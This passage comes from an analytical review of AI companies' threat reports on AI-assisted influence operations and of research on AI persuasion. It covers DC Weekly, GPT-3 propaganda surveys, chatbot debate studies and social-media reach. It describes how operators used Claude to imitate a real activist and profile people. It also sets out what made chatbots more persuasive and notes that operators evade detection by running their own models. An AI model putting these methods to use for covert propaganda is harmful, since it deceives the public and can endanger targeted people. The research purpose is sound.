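On Nimmo's scale, a Category Three operation has spread to several communities on several social media platforms. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because it found matching videos on several channels and accounts on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. It also said it found no evidence that the content reached a wider audience outside those accounts. The operator targeted one community, rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Category Two seems more accurate on that evidence. Category Three would be defensible if independent users had chosen to post the videos, but Anthropic did not establish who controlled the channels.

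Anthropic put the UAE campaign in Category Three because it was active on several platforms, but the Malaysian and MEK operations were too, and Anthropic put them in Category Two. The Iranian rating has a similar weakness, since channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards may belong to the same community as the institutions that supplied the material.

The account of the UAE campaign is also inconsistent. The operator, whom Anthropic linked to UAE officials, ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its case study says it could not confirm that any of it reached its intended audience. If the speeches took place, diplomats heard material written for a government and presented as independent testimony, and the rating may be too low.

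A Three from Anthropic therefore may not mean the same as a Three from OpenAI. OpenAI gave that rating to Fish Food, which wrote for the popular Russian network Rybar. Averaging the two companies' ratings or drawing a trend from them would be unwise.

In the MEK case, the rating also doesn't measure most of the harm. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold political conversations with his contacts in Iran. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know this. The operators also used an archive of almost 52,000 messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people. An operation like this could endanger someone in Iran and still be rated Category Two.

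### Limits of the evidence

Anthropic chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and novel, and it warned that they "aren't typical misuse". In 2025 it had called its examples representative of broader patterns. Neither report gives the total number of influence operations Anthropic found, so readers can't tell what proportion failed or whether such operations are becoming more common. Anthropic has occasionally published figures for overall use, such as an estimate, quoted in Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, that election-related activity was less than 0.5% of use in 2024, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US election. That estimate appears to include legitimate questions about voting, so it can't be used to measure propaganda.

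AI companies also see only what happens on their own models. The Bangladeshi operator probably took Claude's image prompts to another company's product, and the Chinese police teams in OpenAI's February 2026 report mostly ran models on their own machines. TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories* argues that serious operators will also run their own models, because a hosted service can detect them and cut them off. The threat reports would then mainly describe careless or less capable operators. But Anthropic caught people working for Iranian institutions and the UAE government using Claude for sensitive plans, so some state actors evidently accept the risk, though nobody knows how much more they do elsewhere.

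Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly observe an operation once it is live, so it depends on public posts, other companies' data and outside reporting. Some of the most impressive figures come from the operators, who may have reason to exaggerate to clients or superiors. An operation may also appear to have no audience because investigators failed to find its posts, or because a company banned it before the posts could spread. Neither case shows that the operation was incapable of attracting an audience.

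Measuring uplift requires comparing an operation with the same operation without AI, and none of these reports does that. Every network in Meta's latest report used AI, so none can serve as a control. Investigators could still run a rough test on the Russian state-media desks by counting the outlets' articles and views before and after each account began using Claude. They know roughly when that was, and the outlets' archives are largely public. Other things would have changed too, but the result would be more informative than an estimate of how many editors the model replaced.

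### What the companies can see

Before AI companies began publishing threat reports, outside researchers had trouble tracing posts to whoever had generated them. In *The AI propaganda bots are here* (2024), DiResta recalled that her team had seen AI-generated accounts replying to people on X but could not establish that a state actor had generated any particular post. An AI company can match a post to the request that produced it, and sometimes to the person who made the request.

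Prompts and uploaded documents also provide strong evidence of deception, even where there is little evidence of its effect, because operators reveal intentions in them that they would never publish. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". An internal document from the UAE campaign called the apparent independence of its social media network, which the operator funded, its "greatest strategic asset". Anthropic also found that the Russian operator in the Central African Republic told Claude to embed pro-Russian and anti-French arguments in the stories it wrote.

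Other investigators can check some of a company's findings. Anthropic's inquiry into the radio station began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and its Kenyan case began with one from OpenAI. Information from OpenAI also led Meta to the Burke Institute's accounts. Meta then added details that OpenAI could not see from its own service, including the advertising budget and the number of followers. Brandt reports that UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute. Such checks can confirm who ran an operation and how many followers it had, but they can't isolate what AI contributed.

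Fewer people may be available to do this work in future. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes how the United States dismantled much of its infrastructure for countering disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. She helped run one of the research projects caught up in that political dispute, so she isn't neutral. Still, the loss of outside investigators gives the companies more control over what the public learns.

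Goldstein and DiResta (2024), in *Propagandists are using AI too*, responded to OpenAI's first report by arguing against both exaggerating and dismissing the threat. They accepted that AI made propagandists more productive, but said that posts still need distribution and that influential real accounts had far more potential than AI-powered fakes. They warned that exaggeration could persuade voters that trolls were behind every post, or that a candidate had lost because of a campaign hardly anyone saw. But if companies stopped looking, operators could build their followings undisturbed. Goldstein and DiResta therefore wanted companies to share enough data for outsiders to check their claims. They also noted that Meta had just removed a Bangladeshi network with 3.4 million followers across 98 pages, and predicted that Americans would give it little attention because no US adversary was behind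 it.

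## What experiments and field studies measured

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that DC Weekly, a Russian propaganda site, published before and after its operators began using a language model partway through 2023. This comes close to a comparison of propaganda with and without AI, which the companies' case reports lack. Other researchers have run persuasion experiments in which people read propaganda or argued with a chatbot.

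### DC Weekly before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It helped spread more than a dozen false stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of the other articles were probably filler to make the site look genuine.

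Wack and colleagues downloaded the site's archive before the BBC exposed the site in December 2023. Until 19 September that year, every article was a near-exact copy of one on another site, usually RT or The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American outlet. From 20 September, searches for the articles' wording found no match, although the facts, quotations and pictures still came from stories that other sites had published that day. One of the first new articles carried a notice that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

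The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times that of the busier part of the period before. They excluded the two months just before the switch, when the site had slowed down. If output had halved in those months, using them as the baseline would have given a ratio of 4.8.

We can estimate the daily figures from the ratio and the total. The sample covers roughly 110 days before the slowdown, 62 days during it and 72 days after the switch. If the site published r articles a day at first and s a day during the slowdown, then

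110r + 62s + (72 × 2.4r) = 22,889

DC Weekly went from an estimated 65–80 articles a day, or about 500 a week, which it produced by copying, to 160–195 a day, or more than 1,100 a week. Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, with a team of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The two totals are hard to compare, because the agency's staff ran fake personas and made memes, while DC Weekly rewrote other people's news.

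Copying an article is easier than rewriting it, but Wack and colleagues suggest that AI increased output by giving the operators more articles to work with. Without AI, they could copy only from sites that already shared their politics, whereas a model could add the desired slant to a Fox News story or translate one from Russian state media. The operators also had the model score stories for importance, presumably to help choose between them.

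Something other than AI may have caused part of the increase. The slowdown beforehand might mean that the operators were already reorganising the site, and the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October gave news outlets more to publish. A statistical test confirmed that output jumped at the switch, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed that week. Wack and colleagues had no similar site without AI for comparison, and they acknowledge that other internal changes may have contributed.

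Their evidence that AI broadened the site's coverage is weaker. They estimated what share p of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article divides more evenly among several. The average rose 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, though the researchers call this "almost twice". Because entropy measures the mix within each article, a site that covered all 28 topics in separate articles would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth. The subjects also changed, with more about guns and crime even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

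To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. With only 20 articles, the test could have missed a small loss of persuasiveness. The study did not measure how many people visited the site before or after the switch.

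Russian operators have since used similar methods in French. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 articles from 84 sites in a pro-Russian network called CopyCop and found leaked instructions on 50 of the sites. One article still contained the model's checklist of completed steps, which included condemning President Macron, praising Putin and removing references to other media. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a sample from the French press. In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues had expected AI to make such telltale copying unnecessary, but these operators evidently made little use of that capability.

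### Reading AI-written propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested GPT-3 against real propaganda in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably linked to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with its main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three versions of each article.

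The researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. As a control, each respondent rated the main claims on four topics without reading about them, and read one article on each of the other two.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
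| GPT-3's articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of three from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

Without any human selection, GPT-3's articles achieved about 83% of the original propaganda's effect (19.1 percentage points, compared with 23). The last row probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because the researchers picked the best articles using survey results that a propagandist wouldn't have, and some of those articles may have ranked highest by luck.

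Even the original propaganda's 23-point effect is a poor guide to what propaganda does outside a survey. Some of the claims were obscure, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, so many respondents probably had no firm opinion beforehand. They also answered immediately after reading.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on more familiar issues. British participants read 200-word messages by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and the published comparisons imply that each model's messages moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The issues and the measure differed from those used to test GPT-3, so this result doesn't show that the newer models were less persuasive.

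### Arguing with a chatbot

The same models were more persuasive in conversation, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The experiments included 76,977 people and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Telling the model to give facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They also used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, a setup that a propagandist could run privately. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o.

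*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 90 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Producing text faster can therefore make a propagandist more persuasive in a long private chat, but a short reply to a post on X offers little chance to use that advantage.

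Among participants surveyed again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From paid participants to strangers

The participants in the 2026 study had signed up for paid research, at about £12 an hour, and their political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A stranger on social media can scroll past. For a campaign that relies on conversation, the number of people persuaded is roughly

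people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage

The experiments estimate the last term. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also estimated the second. They advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as the researchers assumed, the advert would have persuaded three or four people.

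Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–$74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. The comparison depends on their assumption that adverts would have only 1% of their survey effect in real life, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. The median expert they consulted had put the figure for adverts at 14%, which would cut the cost of adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below that of chatbots.

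The prompts emphasised listening and rapport, which may have made their chatbots less persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a similar approach worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. A covert operation also doesn't need to advertise a chatbot, because it can have fake accounts reply to strangers. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or an AI. But the strangers would still have to answer, and the response to an advert doesn't show how often they would.

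### How far the material spreads

Measurements on social media mostly show small audiences. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes a study of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The operators used AI for images and translation, and made the accounts behave more like people, rather than flooding the site with easily generated posts. According to VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, the typical account got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts, but about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 engagements per post.

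Dina Sadek, an analyst at Graphika, reached a similar conclusion in *Some of the largest online propaganda campaigns are using 'AI slop'*. Most of the campaigns' posts on Western platforms got little or no attention, just as before the campaigns used AI routinely.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts on X, of which 6,024 contained AI-generated material. The AI posts were significantly more likely to go viral than the others, even though they tended to come from smaller accounts. Most of them contained images or video, so the result provides little evidence about AI-written text, and possibly few of the posts came from covert operations.

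The sample may also exaggerate the difference. It includes only posts with a correction that X users had written and others had rated helpful, and people rarely correct posts that few people see. A small account's post may have needed to spread widely before anyone corrected it. If AI posts came more often from small accounts, the sample would leave out many AI posts that failed to spread.

Some AI-generated material finds a huge audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels with synthetic presenters that mixed political coverage of the war in Ukraine with invented events, such as the destruction of the port of Mykolaiv. The operators may have wanted advertising money more than political influence. We also don't know how many views similar channels with human presenters would have had.

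### Whether supply was ever the problem

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that fears about AI and elections are overblown because a shortage of misinformation never limited its influence. More of it would matter only if people saw it and believed it, but their attention is limited and most get their news from a few sources they trust. Those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out, and they can already find plenty. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users without generative AI, and researchers still disagree about whether the campaign changed anything.

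Better-quality content doesn't necessarily help propagandists either. Simon and Altay point out that a blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user. They also cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect.

The argument is strongest for fake accounts without followers and weaker where a platform recommends individual posts to people who don't follow the account. If one video in a thousand succeeds, an operator who makes ten thousand can expect ten successes, and AI makes the extra videos easier to produce. AI can also help an operation publish through trusted sources, as when the Iranian operation in OpenAI's October 2026 report placed articles in real news outlets. Simon and Altay wrote that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive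 than the best existing messages before the 2026 experiments found AI more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, though their point about getting people into those conversations still holds.

Operators can buy fake engagement to make it look as if they have an audience. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation*, researchers bought more than 100,000 units of it, delivered by over 30,000 fake accounts on seven platforms, and found that it was still cheap and easy to get. These purchases might at least help a post get recommended to real people.

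The studies test different links between writing a message and changing someone's mind:

| Design | Comparison | Link tested |
|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly's archive | The same site before and after AI | Production |
| Surveys using DC Weekly and GPT-3 articles | AI-written and earlier articles, read by recruited participants | Persuasion |
| Chat experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | AI with static messages (2025) or human persuaders (2026) | Persuasion |
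| Meta adverts by Chen and colleagues | None for the response rate | Distribution |
| Misleading posts on X | AI-generated posts with others that users had corrected | Distribution |
| Engagement with fake accounts and views on YouTube | No matched accounts without AI | Distribution |

The most direct test of whether AI increases an operation's audience would be to randomly assign AI-written and human-written propaganda to the same social media accounts and count the readers. None of these researchers ran that test, which would have required them to spread propaganda.
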